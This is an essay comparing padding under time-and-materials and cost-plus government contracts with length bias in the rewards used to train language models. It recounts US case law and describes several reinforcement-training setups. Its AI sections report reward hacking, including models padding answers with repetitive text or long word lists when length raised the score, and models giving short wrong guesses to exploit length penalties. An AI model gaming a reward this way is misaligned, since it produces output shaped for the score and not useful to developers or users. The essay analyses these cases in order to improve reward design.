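# Padding when effort is paid: time-and-materials billing and length bias in AI reward signals

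## Paying for effort and paying for results

Padding, an old problem in contracting, is extra work or output that raises pay or reward without improving the result. A buyer who cannot tell beforehand how much work a job needs often agrees to pay for the work itself, either by the hour or by reimbursing costs. The contractor can then earn more by doing unnecessary work.

Developers of AI language models face a similar problem when they train a model on scores, because training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. If the score rises with the length of an answer, or with the number of steps or tool calls used to produce it, the model learns to write longer answers or take more steps, whether or not the results improve. Buyers and developers both find visible effort (hours, pages, steps, tool calls) much easier to measure than quality.

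### Four ways to pay a contractor

The US government's purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, defines most of the standard contract types, and this section uses the terms in its rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*. A time-and-materials contract pays fixed hourly rates, which include wages, overhead and profit, plus the actual cost of materials. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, agreed at the start, that does not change with those costs. A firm-fixed-price contract pays a set price whatever the work costs the contractor. A cost-plus-percentage-of-cost contract repays all costs and adds a set percentage of them as profit. Federal law bans this last type, but a law thesis by an Air Force lawyer, *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts* (Roser, 1984), found it still fairly common in private building work.

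In this example, a job needs 1,000 hours of labour, and each hour costs the contractor $100. The table gives the contractor's profit in three cases: an honest job, a job with 200 needless hours, and a job with the right number of hours but labour at $120 an hour. Each kind of waste adds $20,000 to the cost.

| Contract | 1,000 hours at $100 | 1,200 hours at $100 | 1,000 hours at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
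| Time-and-materials, billed at $150 an hour | $50,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost plus 10% | $10,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Firm fixed price of $110,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

The change along each row is the important comparison. The $150 rate is generous, and at $110 the 200 needless hours would add $2,000 to profit, the same as at cost plus 10%. The two contracts therefore reward padding by the hour in the same way, but they differ in how the cost of labour affects profit. If h is the number of hours and w is the cost of an hour, profit is (150 − w) × h on time and materials and 0.10 × w × h at cost plus 10%. Cost-plus profit rises with both h and w, so the contractor gains from buying more hours and from paying more for each one. Time-and-materials profit rises with h but falls as w rises, so the contractor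 wants many hours of cheap labour. One who found people at $80 an hour would make $70,000 on the honest job. The regulation limits the use of cheaper labour by tying each rate to a labour category with its own qualifications.

A fixed fee removes the contractor's incentive to run up costs for more profit, as Roser notes, but it doesn't make padding lose the contractor money. The buyer still pays $20,000 for the 200 needless hours, and a firm with idle staff can assign them to such a job at the buyer's expense. *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2026) therefore describes the contract as providing "only a minimum incentive to control costs". Only a fixed price makes every needless hour the contractor's own loss, which is why *16.202-1 Description* (2026) credits it with the "maximum incentive".

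The same incentive rewards a fixed-price contractor for leaving out necessary work, since skipping 200 hours that the job did need also gains it $20,000. A specification protects the buyer if it is clear enough to expose the missing work, and *FAR Overhaul* recommends fixed-price contracts for jobs that have one. It allows time-and-materials contracts only where nobody can estimate the extent or duration of the work with reasonable confidence. These contracts must also include a ceiling price, the most the buyer will pay, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk. A ceiling of $165,000 on the example job would leave room for 100 needless hours, worth $5,000 in extra profit. Beyond the ceiling, each hour costs the contractor $100 and brings in nothing, just as under a fixed price.

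A fixed-price contract can still pay for effort. Federal agencies may sign a "firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort" contract, usually for a research study, which pays a fixed sum for a stated amount of work. It bases payment on effort "rather than on the results achieved". The White House's executive order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (April 30, 2026) made fixed prices the federal default and requires a written justification for time-and-materials and cost-reimbursement contracts. According to the order, about $120 billion was committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024.

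### How reinforcement training pays a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. Researchers call a model in training the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to write or do next. Some models work as agents, calling tools such as a search engine over many turns. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a task, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answer.

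In each round of reinforcement training, the policy (the model being trained) produces several outputs for the same task, a grader scores them, and an update makes the policy more likely to produce outputs like those that scored higher. The grader may be a fixed rule, another language model, or a reward model trained on human or AI preferences. A score that depends only on whether the final result is right is called an outcome reward.

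Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, set out one widely used version in detail. For each question their policy wrote 16 outputs. A rule checked each final answer against the known one, and another checked the format. Then came a comparison within the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, the other 12 score 0, and all 16 are formatted correctly. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Each output's advantage applies to all of its text, so a needless paragraph in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the reasoning that earned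 the score.

### Effort paid, free or charged

A simple formula covers the ways in which length can enter the score:

R = quality + b × length − c × length

Here R is the reward, b is the amount the grader adds for each unit of length, and c is the amount it subtracts. Length can be measured in tokens, steps or tool calls. Only the difference between b and c matters. The grader rewards effort when b exceeds c, neither rewards nor penalizes it when both are zero, and penalizes it when c exceeds b.

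Developers rarely include b on purpose. It tends to come from how the grader measures quality. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions it detects. The metric ignored synonyms, so a surplus word did not lower the score, and each further word raised the chance of matching the reference answer. The model began to output long lists of emotion words, and its developers added a penalty on the number of words.

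Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, set b explicitly. They were training a small model to answer questions about images. Its reasoning had stayed short and trivial, and they hoped that rewarding length would deepen it. A correct answer earned 1 point, the right format earned 1 point, and each additional token earned 0.001, so a thousand additional tokens earned as much as a correct answer. Responses grew much longer while accuracy stayed roughly flat. When asked where a giraffe stood in relation to a person, the model kept repeating that the giraffe was not above the person, not below the person, and so on, until it hit the token limit. The result is what one would expect from these rewards, though it comes from one small model in a report that the researchers call work in progress.

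A much smaller length reward might have done similar damage, because each output is scored relative to its group. If every output for a question is correct and well formatted, the scores differ only by b × length. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the size of b, so length alone decides which outputs gain probability. The size of a length penalty cancels in the same way. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, avoids this by dropping any group whose task results are all the same before the length term can affect training.

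Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, with a reward based on correctness and format that neither rewarded nor penalized length. Responses still grew steadily longer, and accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of the added length may have come from a length bias in the training formula, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes.

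With respect to padding, an outcome reward is closer to cost plus a fixed fee than to a fixed price. A right answer earns the same however much work went into it, as under a fixed price, but the developer bears the computing cost of needless tokens. That cost affects the policy only if someone writes it into the reward, whereas a contractor on a fixed price pays wages for every needless hour.

Many developers now penalise length when rewarding a model. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which a correct answer scores 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer scores 0. With γ at 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8 and one of 5,000 scores 0.5. *FrogNano* gives its agent a token allowance and penalises successful trajectories that exceed it on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of length adds the same penalty. Meta trained its Muse Spark model to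 maximise correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model at first improved by thinking longer on tests such as AIME, then compressed its reasoning to far fewer tokens, then lengthened it again and scored higher still.

### Padding and useful length

That last increase in length doesn't mean the penalty failed, because extra length is padding only if the result would be just as good without it. All but the first few giraffe sentences are padding, since the answer stands without them. Guo and colleagues give an example of useful length, in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero stops partway through an equation with nested square roots and works through it again from the start. Such rechecking uses tokens, and it became more common as accuracy rose. The model's successor, DeepSeek-R1, uses more tokens on hard problems than on simple ones, but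 its developers report that it still reasons at needless length on some of the simple ones.

In the formula, useful length raises the quality term and padding leaves it unchanged. With a length penalty, padding always lowers the reward, while useful length raises it if the gain in quality exceeds the penalty. However, a token count doesn't distinguish useful length from padding. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates queries for users, describes how a short output may be concise or may be a guess at something popular, and a long one may be redundant or may contain a step that the task required. Rewarding a target length doesn't solve this, since the model can reach the target with repetition.

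A length penalty that ignores this can make guessing the best policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and on a hard question 2,000 tokens of reasoning give a 30% chance of a correct answer while a 100-token guess gives 5%. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token on every output, right or wrong, reasoning earns 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 on average and guessing earns 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. The model then has an incentive to cut needed work, like a contractor on a fixed-price job. *HMPO* (2026) warns of overly short, wrong answers that exploit the length term in this way. Penalizing only correct answers fixes the problem in this example, because reasoning then earns 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 on average and guessing about 0.05.

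Penalizing length is only a partial fix. A flat penalty per token falls most heavily on hard questions, which need longer answers, and *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that naively combining a correctness reward with a length penalty often lowers performance. One remedy is to compare the length of each correct output with that of other correct outputs for the same question, a method *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) takes from earlier work by Arora and Zanette. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), adding a length term to the task reward lowered the task reward at every strength the researchers tried, whereas multiplying the two let the task reward keep rising.

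A shared token limit can also discourage padding, without any penalty per token. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model three mathematics problems at once, with 8,000 tokens for all of them and a reward for the share it got right. The limit acts like the ceiling price in a time-and-materials contract. Extra reasoning that raises the chance of solving the first problem by 20 percentage points increases the expected reward if there is room for it, but lowers it if it crowds out a third problem that the model would have solved half the time. Over 1,000 training steps on the larger of the two models tested, the average total length for the three problems fell from 6,867 tokens to 5,034, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.14 to 0.51. On ordinary tests with one problem at a time, that model used about a quarter fewer tokens than before training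 and was slightly more accurate (69.7% against 68.8%). Much of what it stopped writing was probably padding, though the training may also have taught it better ways to solve the problems.

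## The American ban on cost-plus-percentage-of-cost contracts

The US government relied heavily on cost-plus-percentage-of-cost contracts in the First World War, came to regret them, and has banned them since the 1940s. Auditors and judges then had to work out which payment terms give contractors an incentive to pad. Their decisions deal with sliding fees, commissions and spending caps, which also arise wherever someone pays for effort.

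### Why the government agreed to pay a percentage

The arrangement came from the building trades, where it was fairly common by the late nineteenth century, according to Roser. Builders and their clients argued over what the percentage applied to. In a 1917 New Jersey case, a builder working at cost plus 10% also tried to charge part of its officers' salaries and 10% of the cost of financing the building. The court rejected both charges. The federal government was using cost-plus contracts by 1914, when the Navy found it hard to estimate the cost of experimental work on naval guns, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts*.

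The war made this difficulty common. In 1918 Rear Admiral McGowan listed the goods that the Navy bought at cost plus, among them aircraft, large guns and their shells, ships and optical glass. Manufacturers often had no experience to base a price on, plans kept changing, and raw material prices swung widely. Many firms refused to bid a lump sum, and those that bid one often added a huge allowance for risks that a percentage contract would have taken away from them.

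Its defenders made four arguments, which Roser reproduces. Builders already knew the method from emergency work. A well-equipped firm could start almost at once, without waiting for the detailed plans that a fixed price requires. The government could choose a firm for its record rather than the lowest bidder, who might be a gambler. And a fair-minded contractor, freed from worry about profit, could concentrate on speed, quality and the lowest cost that wartime allowed.

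The last point assumes that the contractor ignores the incentive. The other three are good arguments for repaying costs, but not for making the profit a percentage of them, since a firm on a fixed fee can also start without plans. The best reason for a percentage is that nobody knew how big the jobs would be. A fee set for a small camp is unfair to a builder who ends up building a large one, whereas a percentage fee grows automatically with the job. It also grows when the builder wastes money, and the government had no easy way to tell whether costs had risen because of waste or because the job had grown.

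### From the 1917 warning to the ban

In July 1917, three months after the United States entered the war, delegates from the War, Navy and Commerce Departments and two other federal bodies met to agree on standard contract terms. They concluded that the government and the contractor have opposed interests whenever profit is a percentage of cost. The contractor would be tempted to inflate its own costs and those of its subcontractors, and the government would struggle to check them. In their report, *Uniform Contracts and Cost Accounting Definitions and Methods*, they preferred a sale at a fixed price and noted that Britain had dropped cost-plus contracts after several years' experience, but they accepted that American buyers would still need such contracts in many cases.

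The Fleet Corporation, a wartime agency that bought ships for the government, repaid costs differently. It paid Bethlehem's shipyards the actual cost of each ship plus a fixed profit based on an agreed estimate. If the ship cost less than the estimate, the builder also kept half the difference. For a ship estimated at $1 million and finished for $900,000, the builder would earn a $50,000 bonus. Up to the estimate, each wasted dollar therefore cost the builder 50 cents. These terms also reward a builder for getting a generous estimate at the start. In 1942 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the builder had never promised any special effort to earn its bonus.

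Congress passed the first ban in 1918, in an amendment to that year's housing act. It forbade any work under the act on a "percentage or cost-plus percentage basis". Roser found nothing in the legislative history to explain why. In the same year, the Navy decided that the cost-plus contract had "practically outlived its usefulness" for supplies and materials.

Between the wars the government had little need for rushed purchases, and the subject became part of a wider argument about war profits. The financier Bernard Baruch, testifying before the War Policies Commission in 1931, called for a permanent ban on percentage contracts because they gave industry an incentive to waste labour and materials. In 1934 the Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye to investigate the munitions industry. Nye wanted a government monopoly of arms manufacture. Congress considered about 200 bills and resolutions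 on war profits in this period, but none outlawed the percentage contract.

Congress imposed the ban in 1940 as a condition of letting the War Department negotiate contracts without advertising for bids. Some senators feared a return to the old system, and the Senate first voted to forbid "the cost-plus system of contracting" altogether. Negotiators from the two houses narrowed the ban to cost plus a percentage of cost, and allowed cost plus a fixed fee when the Secretary of War thought it necessary. The laws of 1940 also limited the fixed fee to 6% or 7% of estimated cost. Congress repeated the ban in the First War Powers Act of December 1941 and the Second in 1942.

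These were wartime measures. The Armed Services Procurement Act of 1947, which became law in February 1948, made the ban permanent for the military, and an act of 1949 did the same for civilian agencies. The rule, a single sentence, forbids the "cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost system of contracting". Auditors and judges have relied on the word "system" to strike down arrangements that nobody had labelled as percentage contracts.

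### How much padding there was

The evidence on this is thin. The largest figure comes from a House committee that investigated the building of army camps in the First World War. According to the Associated Press, the committee's Republican majority estimated that the government lost about $78.5 million on 16 camps, and blamed waste, inefficiency and graft under cost-plus contracts. The Democratic minority defended the officials in charge. The estimate is therefore partisan, and it combines padding with corruption and bad management.

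A Senate committee wrote in 1936 that contractors on percentage terms were generally admitted to have made exorbitant profits in the First World War. Justice Hugo Black quoted the passage in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Muschany v. United States* (1945). But large profits don't show that contractors padded their bills, since 10% of a bill that is large for good reasons is also a large profit.

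Black also quoted a more specific story, told by a senator in the 1940 Senate debate, about a shipbuilder paid cost plus 10%. The company included in its costs the wine, liquor and cigars on trial trips, the prize for the woman who christened the ship, and the upkeep of company representatives in China and Japan. The government repaid all this and added 10%. The story is believable and matches the court disputes after the war over what counted as a cost, but it is one anecdote from a politician who was arguing for the ban.

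The best-documented figures come from a much later audit of five contracts, reported in Gutmann (1978), *Payments on Air Force Aircraft Maintenance Contracts Violate Cost-Plus-a-Percentage-of-Cost Prohibition*. Under one contract, the firm E-Systems sent aircraft components to subcontractors for repair, then added set percentages for overhead and profit to the subcontractors' invoices. In the first year these repairs cost $1,634,000, 46% more than the estimated $1,118,000. E-Systems made about $500,000 in profit on them over 40 months. On another contract, for F-4 fighters, materials were estimated at $17,300 but billed at about $536,300.

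Neither increase proves padding. The aircraft may have needed more repairs than anyone expected, and the Air Force had made two large changes to the F-4 contract. The auditors did not check whether the cost of repairs overran by more than the cost of new materials, which E-Systems also bought under the first contract but earned no profit on. A much larger overrun on repairs would have made the percentage a likely cause. The auditors had no legal reason to make this comparison, because whether a contract breaks the ban depends only on its terms and not on what the contractor did under it.

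### The four-part test

Congress did not define the forbidden system. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress under an official called the Comptroller General, worked out a test, and the federal courts later adopted it. A contract breaks the ban if:

1. it sets a percentage rate in advance;
2. the rate applies to the actual costs of the work;
3. nobody knows at signing how much the contractor will receive; and
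4. that amount rises in step with the costs.

In *Urban Data Systems, Inc., Petitioner, v. the United States, Respondent* (1983), the Federal Circuit applied the test to two subcontracts under which Urban, a small business, supplied paper computer forms. One had a base price of $1,193,672. If an audit after delivery supported a higher price, Urban would receive its costs plus 10%, up to a maximum of $1,544,943. The court readily found that these terms met every part of the test.

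The other subcontract looked safer, because its price could only fall. After the audit, the parties would subtract any costs that Urban had expected but not incurred, along with the 5% profit on them. Suppose Urban had estimated its costs at $1,000,000 and set a price of $1,050,000. If it then spent only $900,000, the price would drop by $105,000 to $945,000, which is its costs plus 5%. By saving $100,000, Urban would have cut its profit from $50,000 to $45,000. The contract appeals board that first heard the case pointed out that the audit would have brought Urban's payment to the same figure even if the stated price had been a million dollars higher.

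Urban argued that the government had insisted on these clauses. The judges replied that officials cannot commit the government to terms that Congress has forbidden. The court also required no proof that Urban had wasted money. It quoted an earlier decision, about an executive whose bonus was 2.5% of the company's billings, in which a "theoretical contravention" was enough. Only the price terms were void, and the court sent the case back so that Urban could recover the market value of the forms.

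A fee can fail the test even if it isn't a percentage. In the late 1970s the US Agency for International Development hired two firms to maintain aircraft that Burma used against the drug trade. The firms received their actual costs on many items, plus a monthly management fee. The fee was $250 if those costs were $5,000 or less, $750 if they were between $5,000 and $10,000, and $500 more for each further $5,000 up to $20,000, with additional steps beyond that. The agency called these "several different fixed fees based on different levels of effort". It added that the firms had little choice of suppliers, and that its own staff and the Burmese government monitored the work.

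In GAO's *Department of State--Method of Payment Provisions* (1980), the Comptroller General ruled against the agency because the fee, though set in dollars, still rose with costs. The steps change the incentive a little. An extra dollar of cost in the middle of a step earns the firm nothing, but a firm with $9,900 of costs near the end of the month could earn another $500 by spending $101 more. Over many months, the fee comes to roughly 10% of any added cost. The Comptroller General accepted that the monitoring was real but held that it could not make the contract legal, though it might help show that the government had paid a reasonable price.

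The ban even covers payments that contain no profit. In the 1950s several military contracts paid for overhead at a set percentage of wages, in one case 115%. GAO objected that a contractor whose wage bill rose would collect more for overhead even if its actual overhead had not changed. The Defense Department stopped doing this in 1956. In 1962 Congress made an exception for universities, which can still agree on such rates in advance.

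### A land agent's commission

The hardest case is the one in which Black dissented. In 1940 the War Department wanted 18,000 acres at Weldon Spring, Missouri, for a munitions plant. It hired an agent, R. Newton McDowell, to get landowners to sign options, which were offers to sell at a stated price. He received 5% of the price of each parcel. The owners formally paid this commission, but they added it to their asking prices, so in effect the government paid it. McDowell quickly collected 270 options. The government had completed 129 purchases, for about $1 million, when complaints about the prices led to an investigation, and the government repudiated the rest. Two groups of owners, the Muschanys among them, asked the courts to hold the government to the agreed prices.

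The Muschanys had bought their land in 1939 for about $1,000, and their option price was $4,500. Eight government witnesses valued the land at $1,972 on average, while seven witnesses for the owners put it at $4,546. If the government's witnesses were right, the inflated price cost the public $2,528, about twenty times the extra $126 McDowell earned in commission.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the contracts by five votes to three. Justice Stanley Reed wrote for the majority that Congress had been concerned about contractors who already hold a binding promise to repay future costs and can then run them up. At Weldon Spring the government had made no such promise. Each option stated a price, and the government could refuse it. When the government accepted, it knew the exact cost of the land and McDowell's commission, and nothing that McDowell or the owner did later could change either figure.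 Reed compared this to a firm that calculates a bid by adding a percentage to its expected costs, which Congress clearly had not outlawed. Congress had also limited land commissions to 2% in a later naval spending law, which suggests that it thought commissions lawful. Reed conceded that the arrangement may have been "improvident", but that did not make it illegal.

Black, joined by Justices Felix Frankfurter and Wiley Rutledge, pointed out that the harder McDowell worked to bring a price down, the smaller the commission would be. Black argued that Congress had condemned percentage contracts because they reliably push costs up, and that uncertainty about the final figure had little to do with it. Everyone agreed that the ban would have applied if McDowell had bought the land and resold it to the government at a markup. Black thought it absurd that the arrangement became legal because McDowell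 took on even less risk.

The disagreement is over whether the government's right to refuse really protected it. Reed is correct that a buyer who sees the final price before committing has a defence that a buyer under a cost-plus contract lacks, but that defence works only if the buyer can judge the price. In this case the government mostly could not. The office that approved the options had three officers and about 41 civilians to handle between 12,000 and 15,000 parcels across the country. It accepted the Muschanys' option four days after McDowell recommended it, without doing its own appraisal.

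Black also repeated some of the lower court's findings about other parcels. McDowell had recommended the same piece of land at $4,500, then at $10,000, then at $4,900. One owner had turned down a request from McDowell's representative to raise the asking price by $50 an acre. The majority set this conduct aside because it did not concern the Muschanys or the other owners in the case. Still, a request by a buyer's agent that a seller charge more is far more direct evidence of padding than an overrun or a large profit.

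McDowell's commission would probably still fall outside the ban under the later four-part test. The rate was set in advance, but it applied to a price the government had approved, and McDowell had no costs to be reimbursed. The test identifies only one kind of contract that rewards higher spending, and others, such as this commission, can reward it just as much and remain legal.

### Why a ceiling does not cure the contract

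A buyer can guard against runaway costs by setting a limit, as the Air Force did in a contract with Curtiss-Wright Europa that the Comptroller General reviewed in 1958. The parties estimated costs at $24,884,447 and set the fee at 8.5% of actual costs, up to a maximum of $2,115,553. Costs and fee together could not exceed $27 million, so the limit took effect once costs reached about $24.9 million. The table shows what the company would have made at different levels of cost, assuming that it had to finish the work at its own expense beyond the limit.

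| Actual costs | Government pays | Contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 million | $21.70 million | $1.70 million |
| $22.00 million | $23.87 million | $1.87 million |
| $24.00 million | $26.04 million | $2.04 million |
| $24.88 million | $27.00 million | $2.12 million |
| $26.00 million | $27.00 million | $1.00 million |

Below the limit, the contractor earns 8.5 cents on every dollar of cost. If it could do the job for $22 million but let the cost rise to $24 million, it would gain $170,000 and the government would pay $2.17 million more. Waste hurts the contractor only when the cost exceeds $24.9 million.

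The Air Force argued that the contract had a safeguard because the fee would shrink if costs came in low. But a fee that shrinks when the contractor saves money discourages saving. The Air Force also pointed to its close supervision of labour and materials. According to Roser, GAO had once accepted a ceiling combined with supervision as enough protection, but had ruled otherwise since 1945. The Comptroller General found that the supervision was no more than any cost-reimbursement contract involves, and held that the contract broke the ban.

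The Federal Circuit reached the same conclusion about the maximum prices in Urban's subcontracts. It also worried that if a ceiling made these contracts legal, the parties could get around the ban by agreeing on a high one.

A ceiling is still useful because it limits the total damage. If Curtiss-Wright's honest cost had been $24.8 million, the company could have gained less than $10,000 by padding. But a buyer can set a ceiling that close to the honest cost only if it already has a good idea of what the job should cost, and then it could usually have asked for a fixed price. Time-and-materials contracts, which remain legal, also reward padding below their ceiling price.

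### Subcontracts

After the bans of 1940, agencies stopped signing percentage contracts, but their contractors went on signing them with subcontractors, especially in building. In one case, the War Department hired Day and Zimmerman, a construction firm, at cost plus a fixed fee, and the firm gave about $150,000 of the work to a subcontractor at cost plus a percentage. Day and Zimmerman had no reason to pad because its fee was fixed, but the subcontractor earned more when its costs rose, and the government repaid the subcontractor's bills in full. In March 1942 the Comptroller General ruled that the ban covered such subcontracts, because contractors could otherwise evade it by passing the work on.

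Under a firm fixed price, the main contractor pays for a subcontractor's padding out of its own profit, so the government does not need to forbid percentage subcontracts. The current rule in *FAR Overhaul* follows this reasoning. It says agencies "must not" use the percentage system, and it requires every main contract except a firm-fixed-price one to include a clause forbidding percentage subcontracts.

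It can be hard to tell in practice whether a contract breaks the ban. E-Systems' repair subcontractors worked at fixed prices, and the only percentage was the markup E-Systems added to their invoices. GAO's August 1978 follow-up report says the Air Force rejected the auditors' view that this was illegal, maintaining that the markups were properly agreed rates for working out firm prices.

### What the government may do instead

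The main substitute is cost plus a fixed fee, which kept most of what the wartime defenders had valued. Congress allowed the Navy to use it for distant bases in 1939 and for work inside the United States in 1940. According to the Navy Department Library, it saved much time because building could begin before the plans were complete. The fee changes only if the work changes. A contract appeals board once refused a contractor's request for a larger fee to reflect higher wages. The work was the same, so a higher fee would have amounted to a percentage of cost.

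This type of contract had critics too. In June 1942 A. J. May, the chairman of the House Military Committee, recommended ending it in all but exceptional cases because it encouraged extravagance, according to Papers Past's *American Scandal*. The fee is the same whether costs are high or low, so his complaint goes too far if it means that the contractor profits from waste. For the same reason, a legal handbook of 1941, which Black quoted, goes too far in claiming that the contractor gains by keeping costs low.

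A fee set as a percentage of estimated cost is also legal. One advertising contract tied the fee to "costs being paid", which sounds like the forbidden system. GAO let it stand because the parties in fact calculated the fee from an estimate made for each order, and extra spending after that did not raise it. The contractor has a reason to argue for a high estimate, as the wartime shipbuilders did, but the buyer can challenge the estimate before any money is spent.

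The parties can also settle the profit after the work is done. In *National Electronic Laboratories, Inc. v. United States*, a company had supplied the Army with seven shutter assemblies for about $31,700, under a contract that let the two sides revise the price once they knew the costs, considering how efficiently and ingeniously the company had worked. The Army cut the price, and the company went to court, claiming that the contract was an illegal percentage contract. The court disagreed. With no rate set in advance, the company could not count on a reward for extra spending, and a reviewer who noticed waste could reduce its profit.

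This protection disappears if the reviewers become predictable. Roser warns officials against routinely applying a contract's original profit rate to the cost of later changes, because a contractor who expects the usual 10% has the same incentive as one who was promised it. The protection also depends on reviewers being able to recognise waste, and the approvals at Weldon Spring show that a hurried office may notice very little.

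Another legal type, the cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, needs less judgment of this kind. The parties agree on a target cost and a target fee. A set formula then lowers the fee as costs rise above the target and raises it as they fall below. Padding therefore costs the contractor money, as it did under the shipbuilders' savings bonus. But the contract also sets a minimum fee, and once the fee has fallen to that level, further waste costs the contractor nothing.

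## Hourly billing: what the rules require and what experiments found

The hourly rate in a time-and-materials contract includes profit, so a contractor that bills $150 for an hour that costs it $100 earns $50 from each unnecessary hour. Congress banned contracts that set profit as a percentage of cost because they reward waste in the same way, but federal agencies may still sign time-and-materials contracts.

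### Why an hourly rate is lawful

The ban covers payment set as a percentage of the contractor's actual costs, and an hourly rate doesn't depend on those costs. For materials, the contractor recovers only what it paid. The contract therefore lacks one of the four elements in GAO's test.

Roser concedes that time-and-materials contracts have much the same drawback as percentage contracts, since in both the contractor controls the direct costs that its profit depends on. The legal difference, in Roser's account, is that time-and-materials contracts don't add a percentage to those costs. This distinction is thin, because a fixed rate removes the incentive to pay more for each hour of labor but leaves the incentive to bill more hours. As long as the contractor's costs stay at $100 an hour, a rate of $150 pays the same as cost plus 50%.

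Adding a percentage to the cost of materials makes the contract illegal. In 1967 GAO reviewed a Department of Agriculture contract that paid for materials at cost plus 15% for overhead and 10% for profit. The Comptroller General told the department to cancel it and buy the work some other way. Under those terms, a needless part costing $1,000 would have earned the contractor at least $100 in profit. The contractor could have legally earned as much from two needless hours at $50 each. A markup can be legal if it applies to a price that is already fixed. In 1975 GAO accepted a fee set as a percentage of a subcontractor's fixed-price proposal, but rejected the same kind of fee on the subcontractor's invoices.

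Roser describes a case that shows how much this distinction leaves out. In 1983 Air Force auditors questioned a fixed-price contract for a study called "Defendable Modular Array Basing". The contract covered up to 15,053 hours of engineering and up to $32,283 of other costs, and the price fell if the contractor used less of either. This refund made the fixed price close to hourly pay, because a contractor that finished early had to give money back. The auditors and the Air Force's lawyers worried about the other costs. Each unspent dollar there reduced the price by about $1.08, so each dollar spent earned the contractor about 8 cents of profit. The lawyers concluded that this broke the ban, though at most about $2,700 of profit was at stake. The refund for unused hours covered far more of the work, but it involved no percentage of cost. The lawyers had little enthusiasm for such contracts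 in general, but wrote that no law forbids a stupid business arrangement.

### Four safeguards

Since the law permits hourly billing, the government relies on purchasing rules to limit padding. The first, in *FAR Overhaul*, restricts time-and-materials contracts to work whose extent, duration or cost nobody can estimate with reasonable confidence. Officials should also stop using these contracts once experience allows a firmer price, and must record how they plan to move later purchases of the same work to fixed prices. This keeps hourly billing away from routine jobs, but also concentrates it in jobs where the buyer has no good estimate to compare with the bill.

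The second safeguard is a written finding that no other type of contract is suitable. The contracting officer must sign it before the work starts, and if the contract could run for more than three years, the head of the contracting organisation must approve it too. This requirement discourages officials from choosing hourly billing just to avoid writing a proper specification, but it doesn't reduce what the contractor earns from a needless hour.

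The third is surveillance. The regulation states that hourly contractors have "no positive profit incentive" to control costs or use labour efficiently, so the government must watch for inefficient methods. This understates the problem, because a contractor that works faster bills fewer hours and earns less. Roser writes that these contracts need almost constant surveillance. A supervisor can check fairly easily that someone with the right qualifications worked the hours billed, but judging whether the job needed those hours is much harder, especially when nobody could estimate its length beforehand.

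The rules tie each rate to a category of labour and also limit profit within a group of companies. If a contract was awarded without competition, the rate for work by a sister company generally may not include profit for that company, but it may include profit for the main contractor. Without this limit, two companies in the same group could both profit from the same hour of work.

The fourth safeguard is the ceiling price. The courts and GAO held that a ceiling does not make a percentage contract legal, but a time-and-materials contract must have one. Officials may raise it later if they analyse whether that is in the government's interest and record their decision. If they also change the general scope of the work, they must follow the rules on competition. The ceiling is therefore firm only if officials are willing to refuse an increase. A contractor that reaches it with the job nearly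 finished is in a strong position to ask for more, because the government has already paid for most of the work and a replacement would first have to learn it.

### Executive Order 14402

The White House order of April 30, 2026 that made fixed prices the federal default, Executive Order 14402, added another check. The contracting officer must justify any other kind of contract in writing to the head of the agency, who must personally approve it, or delegate the approval to a non-career official, if its value exceeds a threshold:

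| Agency | Threshold for approval |
|---|---|
| Department of War (Defense) | $100 million |
| NASA | $35 million |
| Department of Homeland Security | $25 million |
| All others | $10 million |

Contracts for emergencies, major disasters and military contingencies do not need this approval. Neither do contracts for research and development or the early development of major systems, where nobody can specify the result in advance. The order also gave each agency 90 days to review its ten largest contracts without fixed prices and try to renegotiate them. Earlier presidents had also discouraged such contracts. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, cites a March 2009 memorandum in which President Obama warned agencies against relying too heavily on cost-reimbursement contracts.

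In June 2026 four senior procurement officials issued *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), which told agencies to adopt new contract rules by July 15. The rules are narrower than the order in that they require the special justification only for contracts at or above the thresholds. For smaller contracts, officials still only have to explain their choice in the contract file. At $150 an hour, $10 million buys about 67,000 hours, or roughly 33 people working full time for a year, so a good deal of hourly work stays below that threshold.

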